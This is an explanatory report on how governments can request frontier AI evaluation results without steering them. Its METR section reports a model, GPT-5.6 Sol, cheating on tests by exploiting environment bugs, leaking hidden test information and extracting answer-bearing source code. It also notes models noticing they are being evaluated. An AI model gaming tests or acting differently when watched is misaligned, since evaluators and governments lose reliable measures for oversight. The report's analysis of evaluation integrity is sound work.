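# How governments can learn what frontier AI evaluations found without shaping the findings

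## What governments ask for, and how asking can change the answer

Frontier models are among the most generally capable AI models available at a given time. The companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test them before and after release, as do a small number of outside organisations and government units. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network without help, and another whether a determined user can get it to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Governments are particularly interested in testing before public release, called pre-deployment testing, because they can still ask for a fix or a delay.

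Most of the people who know the results work for companies or institutes over which the same governments have power as regulators, customers, funders or employers. If an official's question leads an evaluator to think the government wants a certain answer, the evaluator may therefore run a different test, or write up the same test in milder words.

### Who holds the findings

The developer is the company that trains the model. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some now work as embedded evaluators, inside a developer and with access comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a developer with too much control over these evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. Government means ministries, regulators,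 legislatures and the state's own testing units. Britain's testing unit is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US unit, in the Commerce Department, was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed CAISSI in 2026.

A unit of this kind evaluates AI from within a ministry, questioning developers while also answering questions from its own superiors. This position creates a risk that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls a "structural threat" in its government auditing standards, meaning that an audit body's place within government may affect its ability to work and report objectively.

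Developers now hold most of the control over evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observed that frontier companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. US law has slowly begun to change this. An Illinois act passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, but only from 2028. California's law of September 2026 creates an official status for evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

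### What a government may want to know

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the case for giving governments safety information. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry. Developers know how they built their systems and what the tests showed, but policymakers mostly do not, and they cannot choose sensible rules without that knowledge. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products rest. Regular reporting would reveal risks sooner, give careless developers a reason to improve, and let officials aim their rules at real problems. For example, a government office that learned of a new hacking capability could bring in the state's security experts and ask for further tests.

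Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report training runs and planned uses, which are commercially sensitive, only to governments. Developers would report test results, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts, and other developers that report in return. They acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that a company may misreport, by accident or on purpose. Their remedies include safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from its reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They say a government that receives such reports should have secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence, meaning a motive to act impartially on the information. They give little attention to the possibility that officials might affect a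 report before receiving it.

An information request is any government question or demand for data, documents or access, whether answering is voluntary or required by law. Governments may request scores, methods, raw transcripts or incident reports. Scores are short and look comparable, but they mean little without the methods: the tasks, the tools the model had and the rule for counting a success. Raw transcripts record everything the model wrote and did, so a reader can check whether it failed at a task or declined to try. Incident reports cover events outside the laboratory, and Kolt and colleagues would include near misses.

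A government may also want access to the model so that its own staff can test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides such access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from "black-box", where testers can only send queries and read the output, to "white-box", where they can inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. Testers with too little of any of the three are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

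Finally, a government may ask for an expert's judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release. This is often what a minister most needs, and it is probably the easiest answer to influence, because no score or transcript can settle the question.

None of this material needs to go to everyone in full. Redaction, which means removing confidential material before a report is shared or published, allows several versions of one report. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full text to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and also to a regulator or court where something needs correcting. The public would get a statement of the scope, the overall result and its limits.

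### Asking, choosing and deciding

A government can ask what an evaluator found, choose what to test, choose how to run or score the test, and decide what should follow from the result. Officials may do all four in one meeting, which makes them easy to confuse, but they require different permissions.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) showed that a country can take part in an evaluation with little control over it. In a joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record doesn't show that Kenyan researchers ran the models. Adan and colleagues separate authority over the design of a test (the tasks, the metrics, what counts as harm) from authority over the computers,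 money and model access that the test needs. A government can hold the second kind of authority without taking the first, for example by paying for a test but not writing its scoring rule.

Any authority with a lawful reason to know can legitimately ask what an evaluator found, subject to confidentiality. The evaluator must be free to give an answer the authority doesn't want. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot use missing information to pass.

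Governments also have a legitimate role in choosing what evaluators test. Which dangers deserve regulation is a political question, and Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not settle it alone. But adding a topic is much safer than removing one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as they go, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its promises while serious risks go unexamined. An official who gets a topic dropped narrows the inquiry just as a company would, and should at least have to give reasons on the record.

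The evaluator should mainly decide how to test and score a model. These choices can matter a great deal. METR got three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the runs. A public body may set minimum standards that apply to everyone and that evaluators know in advance, but it should not adjust the scoring for one model after seeing the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, metrics and success criteria before they have results, which also makes later changes visible.

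The government and the developer should decide how to respond to a finding. An evaluator may recommend a response, but a minister who reads that a model is dangerous may still have reasons to permit its release, and can answer publicly for that choice.

Direction, meaning telling a developer or evaluator what to do, which method to use or what to conclude, is therefore sometimes proper. Suppose an evaluator reports that users can easily talk a model out of its safeguards. A regulator with the legal power to do so may order the developer to repair them. When the developer changes the model, the original finding still describes the earlier version, and a new test can show whether the repair worked. If the regulator instead tells the evaluator to call the safeguards adequate, the model stays the same but the record becomes wrong, which misleads everyone who relies on it, including the regulator's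 successors.

Commenting on a draft falls between the two. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and put its objections on file, but not steer the conclusions. The same rule would suit government officials. A similar division applies to national audit offices, which examine the executive. The OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* asks the executive to refrain from political interference in the audit and also to carry out the auditors' recommendations, so a government that stays out of the findings is still expected to act on them.

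### The channels of influence

Improper influence is any pressure, explicit or implied, that moves a finding for reasons other than evidence. It can travel through several channels, illustrated here with invented examples:

- Explicit orders: a minister's office tells a testing unit to delete a paragraph.
- Repeated questions: officials ask five times whether the team is sure about an alarming result, and never ask about a reassuring one.
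- Control of publication: a department releases the favourable reports and keeps the others "under review".
- Timing: an evaluator gets three days for work that needs three weeks, because an announcement is due.
- Funding: a budget shrinks in the year after an unwelcome report.
- Appointments: a director's contract comes up for renewal while her team is finishing its conclusions.
- Contracts and licences: a developer waiting for an export licence learns that the licensing department would like a quieter summary.
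- Self-censorship: an evaluator softens a sentence that nobody has complained about, expecting that somebody will.

GAO's standards cover about half of these. Their examples of undue influence include outside interference with scope, procedures, appointments or pay; unreasonable time limits; restrictions on funds; authority to overrule a report's content; and threats to replace the auditor over a disagreement. The examples do not include repeated questions, licences or self-censorship. When one party requests an audit of another, the standards' independence requirements apply to the auditor's relationship with the party being audited. Applied to AI, this rule would protect an evaluator's independence from the developer much more than its independence from the government that commissioned the work, although the standards' general warning about outside pressure would still apply.

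The missing channels matter because the US government has so many other dealings with developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists some of them: 2025 Pentagon agreements with four frontier companies worth up to $200 million each, export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement, and the security authorisations that determine which products agencies may buy. It argues that a company in that position has every reason to anticipate what the evaluator prefers, even without being pressured. The paper is an opinion piece about hidden biases in models, and it documents no case of a developer doing this. The incentive is still plausible, and its effects would be hard to document because self-censorship leaves no record such as a letter or phone call.

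Anyone trying to tell a question from pressure can use the test in GAO's standards, which is whether a reasonable and informed outsider who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the auditor was independent. An evaluator can fail this test even if it has not changed its findings.

### An invented example: suppressed flags

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one frontier model in five is dangerous. An evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous models, mistakenly flags 10% of the safe ones, and gives the rest an all-clear. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the evaluator raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones. Now suppose pressure suppresses half of the correct flags and half of the false ones, so those models get an all-clear instead.

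| Per 1,000 models | Flags | Dangerous among the flags | All-clears | Dangerous among the all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 260 | 180 (69%) | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Half of all flags suppressed | 130 | 90 (69%) | 870 | 110 (12.6%) |

Losing some flags does not change the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. If *k* is the share of flags that survive, that chance is 0.2 × 0.9*k* divided by (0.2 × 0.9*k* + 0.8 × 0.1*k*), and *k* cancels out. It does not cancel for an all-clear, where the chance of danger is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9*k*) divided by [0.2 × (1 − 0.9*k*) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.1*k*)]. If half the flags survive, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 12.6%, more than four times the 2.7% when all of them survive.

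Pressure to soften findings therefore makes all-clears less reliable. Checking the remaining flags will not reveal the problem, because they are as reliable as ever, and a reader who does not know of the pressure will still believe that an all-clear carries a 2.7% risk. The visible sign is that flags become rarer, which would also happen if models were getting safer. Pressure for alarming findings makes flags less reliable instead. If officials get half of the all-clears turned into flags, an all-clear still carries a 2.7% risk, but a flag now indicates a risk of only 30%.

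The example assumes that suppression affects correct and false flags equally. If it affects only the correct ones, perhaps because the most serious findings attract the most attention, the chance that a flag is correct falls to 53%, and the chance that an all-clear is wrong is 13.3%.

### The cost of not asking

The numbers would be the same if a developer suppressed the flags. A government that never asks, for fear of influencing the findings, will depend on what developers volunteer, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Kalkar and colleagues quote the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" as a description of an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show.

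Governments do better to use their power to give evaluators more access. A law can compel a developer to hand over documents, provide a model or allow enough time for testing, without dictating what the evidence means. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing, evaluators write down what information they need, and that an arbitrator rule on the developer's objections. A non-interference rule can then let an authority inspect an evaluation body but forbid it to alter that body's conclusions or methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on what external assessments should cover, or on how anyone should disclose and act on the results.

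Arrangements differ widely across countries and fields, but the same questions apply to each. Who may ask, and does the request come from a legislature, a regulator, a minister's office or a security agency? What must the developer or evaluator answer, and what may it refuse or redact? Who controls the method and the publication of the findings, including unwelcome ones? What power does the asker have over the budgets, licences or jobs of the people who answer, and would those people expect to suffer for a finding the asker dislikes?

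## One model, three results: METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, published a summary of its pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. All three figures came from the same tests, so an official who specified the scoring rule could have obtained whichever figure the government preferred.

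### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses its results as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A horizon of 11 hours describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

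The calculation starts with people. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and where it has no reliable times it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and launches six runs of each task. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

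*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *H* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as *H*.

Every run affects the fit, but the longest tasks matter a great deal for a strong model. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it cannot to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

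### Three ways to score a cheat

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several human reviewers check them before METR finalises the scores. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR added that its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

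A small invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the longest tasks, with 4 honest successes, 10 honest failures and 6 cheats. Its success rate is 20% if the cheats count as failures, 29% if the evaluator discards them and 50% if they count as successes. The fitted curve therefore crosses the 50% line at three different task lengths. METR's figures for Sol were:

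| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

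Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, but the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding faults in METR's test environment that a real task may not have. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

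METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. But based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that the model reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

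That conclusion is probably more useful to a government than any of the horizons, but OpenAI, whose model was being tested, supplied part of the evidence for it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

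### A rule that applies above 40 hours

Suppose a law imposed extra security duties on the developer of any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. Sol's developer would have those duties if METR discarded the runs in which Sol cheated or counted them as successes, but not if METR counted them as failures.

An official now asks METR for "the figure with cheating excluded". The phrase could refer to 11.3 hours, which gives cheating no credit, or to 71 hours, which leaves the cheating runs out of the data. The official may only want the data tidied. But if the official has seen both figures and then explains which one the ministry had in mind, that explanation decides whether the law applies, and the official has directed the conclusion. Anyone who later reads the file will see only a technical question, because METR did all the measuring and its name is on the result.

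A ministry that wants the model released would be tempted to use the 11.3-hour figure, while one that wants to restrict it would be tempted to use 71 hours. Under this law, METR's standard method happens to favour OpenAI. It would also give a developer less reason to stop its model from cheating, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower time horizon.

The uncertainty is too large to reliably settle the legal question from either figure. The interval around 11.3 hours reaches 40, and the interval around 71 hours starts at 13. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used for Sol. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put that set at about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A 40-hour horizon is therefore longer than any task the model attempted, and "insufficient evidence" would be a fair answer to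 whether the law applied.

The official chose the scoring rule for one model after seeing the results. The government could properly have set the rule for every model before any testing began.

### Other reasons for experts to disagree

Evaluators make many debatable choices before they score a model, including how much effort to put into capability elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. They adjust the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation the model may use. A hurried effort makes the model look weaker than it is, but too much adjustment can also mislead if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions whose results they later report.

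*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes that mistake as one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, wrote the paper as guidance for third-party evaluators. As a starting point, the paper suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final result.

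Elicitation also takes time. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Whoever sets the deadline can therefore lower a model's score without changing the evaluation method.

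The test questions may themselves be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding problems that developers have used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole set, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed test cases lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so adding a few points to an old score would not correct it. A developer also has an interest in the outcome when it audits a test on which its own models compete.

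METR's particular difficulty has been a shortage of long tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The choice of tasks also affects estimates for older models. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed (METR, 2026).

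The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, included people who failed a task as well as those who succeeded, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis is a blog post with code written almost entirely by AI, so it needs checking as well. If it is right, a government can rely on METR's trend much more than on its figure for any one model, but a 40-hour threshold depends on the figure for one model.

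*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. These should ease the shortage of long tasks, although more capable models will presumably solve them too.

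Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported more signs of such awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. The International Network asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model puts into words, and warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every score but still disagree about whether the model was behaving normally.

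Finally, a result may not carry over to real use. Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR compares its horizons to what a new employee or contractor with little background knowledge could do in the same time. Horizons also vary by subject. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

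The companies' own data point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing certain kinds of code (25%). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and both companies were reporting on their own models. The tasks also differ from METR's, so these figures do not refute its measurements, but they do show that a law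 with a 40-hour threshold has to specify which tasks the 40 hours refer to.

### Asking without choosing the answer

Officials can question all of these choices and still leave the judgement with the evaluator. The simplest way is to ask for the result under every reasonable scoring rule, the data behind it, the limits of the test, and which version the evaluator considers most informative. For Sol, an official might have written, "Please give the horizon for each treatment of cheating, and say how much you trust each one." METR published most of this without a government request.

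The International Network's guidance supports such a request. It advises evaluators to state their objectives before they start, report uncertainty, look for loopholes that models have exploited, and keep full logs with the model version and settings, because an average score is not enough on its own. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a related Canadian paper that argues for maximum transparency except for sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons.

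However, the guidance does not address the hardest question about Sol. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it mostly excludes tests of agents, such as METR's, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

A government that needs a single answer from the three figures can get one by deciding in advance how much doubt it will accept. Suppose the 40-hour law applies whenever the confidence interval reaches 40 hours. It then covers Sol whether METR counts cheating as failure (5 to 40 hours, so only just) or discards the cheating runs (13 to 11,400 hours). If the law applies only when the whole interval lies above 40 hours, it does not cover Sol in either case. Both versions give officials a clear answer without requiring them to choose between those two scoring methods. Choosing between the versions is a political decision about whether the public or the developer should bear the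 risk of an uncertain result. METR's general doubts about the measurement would still apply, so this example illustrates a procedure and does not settle whether the law should cover Sol.

Officials can also ask the evaluator to settle how it will analyse the results before it runs the tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The International Network also considers this best practice, and describes evaluators documenting, reviewing and approving their experiments, and draft reports of the results, before they start work with a model. At that stage an official can argue freely about how to treat cheating, because nobody yet knows whom the choice will favour. The official can also explain what decision the test will inform, which is recommended in a French paper that AISI describes. The drawback is that an evaluator who knows about the 40-hour line also knows which choices will matter.

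A plan cannot foresee everything, either. METR already had a standard way of scoring cheating before it tested Sol, but an official who accepted only the planned figure would have received 11.3 hours and missed the reasons for doubting it. A better plan would set a minimum that the evaluator must report and allow further analyses, as long as the evaluator labels them and gives its reasons.

Commissioning a second team is more expensive but tests more of the method. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so ErnestScribbler could recalculate the horizons. Another outside analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, disputes its 80% horizons. But anyone who reuses METR's results also relies on its tasks. A government that doubts those tasks needs a team with its own, which could be a state unit that tests released models. The government should commission both teams at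 the start and publish both reports. If it hires the second team only after an unwelcome result, it can keep hiring teams until one produces a milder result. Two teams may disagree and leave the minister with two answers, but if they can trace the disagreement to how they scored cheating or to the human times, the minister at least learns what the decision depends on.

Evaluators need this kind of challenge. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that it compares models with a very small, biased sample of people from its own circle. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His objections don't justify that conclusion if the trend is as stable as ErnestScribbler found, but a government should be able to raise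 them with METR. It can ask for written reasons, as long as it questions reassuring results as hard as alarming ones and METR decides whether to change anything. A law that forbids officials to alter a methodology, as EU law does for credit ratings, can still let them criticise it.

If the disagreement survives all this, the report can record it. The evaluator writes the finding, and an official, a company or a member of the evaluator's own staff who disagrees adds a signed statement that identifies the disputed step and works out the alternative. Someone who wanted to discard Sol's cheating runs would have to state the resulting figure of 71 hours and acknowledge that several long tasks would then have no data. Officials still receive one finding to act on, and the critic has to make a checkable argument. A ministry could abuse the procedure by attaching a dissent to every unwelcome report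 until readers discounted them all. Requiring names and reasons, and giving the evaluator a right of reply, would make that more embarrassing but would not stop a determined minister.

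## Credit ratings, science advice and statistics: laws that allow scrutiny and forbid interference

When an official questions METR about its scoring and then leaves the decision to METR, only the official's voluntary restraint protects the finding. Laws on credit ratings and science advice require such restraint, and rules on official statistics limit what ministers can see before the public does. All three fields have had disputes about when questioning becomes interference.

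### What a credit rating examiner may ask

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually given as a grade from AAA down. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue ratings, and the borrower or the bank selling the debt usually pays for them. These agencies resemble AI evaluators in that they are private bodies using technical methods few outsiders can check, the party being assessed often pays them, and governments write rules that depend on their results.

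In the United States, credit rating agencies can register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Ten were registered at the end of 2024. Section 15E(c)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bars the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" used to produce them. Section 15E also requires the SEC to examine every registered agency at least once a year. Examiners must cover eight topics, including whether the agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, and how it handles complaints.

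Article 23 of the EU's Regulation 1060/2009, in its current form (EUR-Lex, 2024), forbids the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Commission and every public authority of a member state from interfering with the content of credit ratings or rating methodologies. The ban needs to be that wide because a finance ministry has an obvious motive to pressure the agency that rates its government's bonds.

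Suppose an agency has rated a mortgage-backed bond AAA. An examiner can ask which version of the published method the analysts used and who approved it, then compare the rating file with that method. If the method tests the bond against a 30% fall in house prices and the analysts used 20%, the examiner may ask who allowed the exception and where they recorded the reason. The examiner may also ask whether the analysts helped negotiate the fee. But the examiner may not tell the agency that 30% is too mild or that the bond deserves AA.

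| Request to the agency | SEC | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Show that you followed your own method | Yes | Yes |
| Give your reasons for changing the method | Yes, and the agency must publish them | Yes, and the agency must first consult the public for a month |
| Show how past ratings compare with what happened | Yes, through performance data that the agency must publish | Yes, and ESMA analyses the agency's own tests |
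| Use our assumption instead of yours | No | No |
| Change this rating | No | No |

The EU regulation also governs how ESMA requests information. A simple request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information ESMA wants and the deadline. It must also tell the recipient that answering is voluntary but that a misleading answer can bring a fine. To compel an answer, ESMA must issue a formal decision, which the recipient can appeal, so a rating agency always knows whether it has to answer. ESMA can also examine records, summon staff to explain them, and inspect offices without warning, but it cannot demand legally privileged documents.

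### Testing a method without choosing it

American and European examiners differ most in how they treat the quality of a method. The SEC (2025) staff report on rating agencies explains that, because of the ban, examiners do not assess the "quality, reliability, or credibility" of methods or ratings. They check whether an agency followed its own procedures for developing and validating a model, which leaves users of ratings to judge quality for themselves.

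EU law requires credit rating agencies to use methods that are rigorous, systematic, continuous and open to validation against historical experience, including by back-testing, which compares past ratings with later defaults. ESMA must verify that agencies carry out back-testing, analyse the results, and check that each agency has a process for taking them into account.

An invented example shows how close this comes to the substance. An agency gives 1,000 bonds a grade that implies a 2% chance of default within five years, so it expects 20 defaults. There are 60. The variance of the number of defaults is

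*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of bonds, *p* is the chance that each defaults, and *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults of any two bonds. If defaults are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is 4.4. Sixty defaults is then about nine standard deviations above the expected number, and the method has clearly failed. But the agency may answer that a housing slump hit all the bonds together. With a correlation of only 0.02, the standard deviation rises to about 20, and 60 defaults is an unlucky result that the method can survive.

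The verdict therefore depends on *ρ*, much as METR's figure for Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. ESMA can ask the agency to justify its value of *ρ* and to show what it did after the bad result. If ESMA ordered the agency to set *ρ* to zero, it would be choosing the agency's method.

### Did the ban protect bad methods in 2008?

Credit ratings failed worst in the financial crisis of 2008, when top-rated mortgage-related securities lost much of their value. The official US inquiry called the three main rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", as quoted in Bloomberg News' *The Bond Raters Still Need to Be Fixed*. A law that forbids regulators to interfere with a rating method looks like a mistake if the method then helps to cause a financial crisis.

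The dates make that charge hard to sustain, because for most of the period there was no examiner for the ban to restrain. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate subcommittee, no government agency routinely examined the rating agencies before Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006. That act both created the power to examine the agencies and banned regulation of their methods. The SEC adopted its rules only in June 2007, in *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations*, and its staff presented examination findings in July 2008, as the SEC later told Congress. By then the agencies had rated most of the securities that failed.

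The Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks for higher grades, inaccurate models and too few staff. Officials were not the main source of the damaging pressure, but government contributed indirectly. Federal rules limited some financial institutions to investment-grade securities, which gave banks and investors a reason to seek high grades and agencies a reason to supply them. A ban on official interference does not address pressure from clients who can take their business to a more generous agency.

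Still, if an examiner had found the faulty models in time, the ban would have prevented the examiner from ordering the agency to assume a steeper fall in house prices, though not from asking whether the agency had validated the models. Supporters of the ban can reply that officials might not have chosen a better assumption, and that a single official method would have spread one mistake across every agency. That is a fair argument against a government-approved model, but a weaker one against merely letting a regulator stop an agency from using a model that has plainly failed.

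Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which kept the ban but added more supervision. The act made clear that rating agencies cannot use the ban as a defence against a fraud case, and it required effective internal controls over how they determine ratings. It also created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC, required public reports on the office's annual examinations, and for the first time explicitly allowed investors to sue the agencies, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

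The law also lets the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. The SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings for that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. It can therefore act on a long record of bad results without writing a method to replace the agency's own, although investors may have lost heavily by then.

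Supervision was slow to work. GAO found in 2010 that the SEC had registered 10 of 11 applicants, in some cases without first resolving concerns its own staff had described. Later examinations found failures that regulators can detect even when they are banned from judging methods. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to keep their analysts separate from the business side.

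The Bloomberg column argues that the reforms missed the root problems. Insurers' use of ratings offers some support for that view. The SEC's 2025 report notes that insurers commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against their investments, and that they increasingly rely on private ratings, which the public cannot see. An insurer that can hold less capital against a higher-rated bond has little reason to look for a strict agency, so leaving such users to judge the quality of ratings works poorly.

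### Where procedure ends and method begins

Even under a clear ban, an agency and its examiner can disagree about whether a question counts as scrutiny or interference. In February 2021 the SEC sued Morningstar's former rating business over 30 securities backed by commercial mortgages. According to the complaint, the agency let analysts adjust important stresses in its model (the assumed falls in a property's income or value) without disclosing that they could. Sherry (2022), in *SEC's suit over Morningstar CMBS ratings clears first hurdle*, reports the SEC's allegation that the adjustments "overwhelmingly" made the stresses milder, which allowed higher ratings and benefited the clients.

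Morningstar replied that the SEC was "attempting to dictate the substance" of its method, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Sues Morningstar's Former Credit Ratings Agency* (2021) reported. The SEC argued that investors could not understand the method from its description and that nobody at the ratings agency properly controlled the adjustments. Both accounts are plausible, because a rule that analysts must document every adjustment concerns procedure but also makes a method that relies on their judgement slower and more expensive to use.

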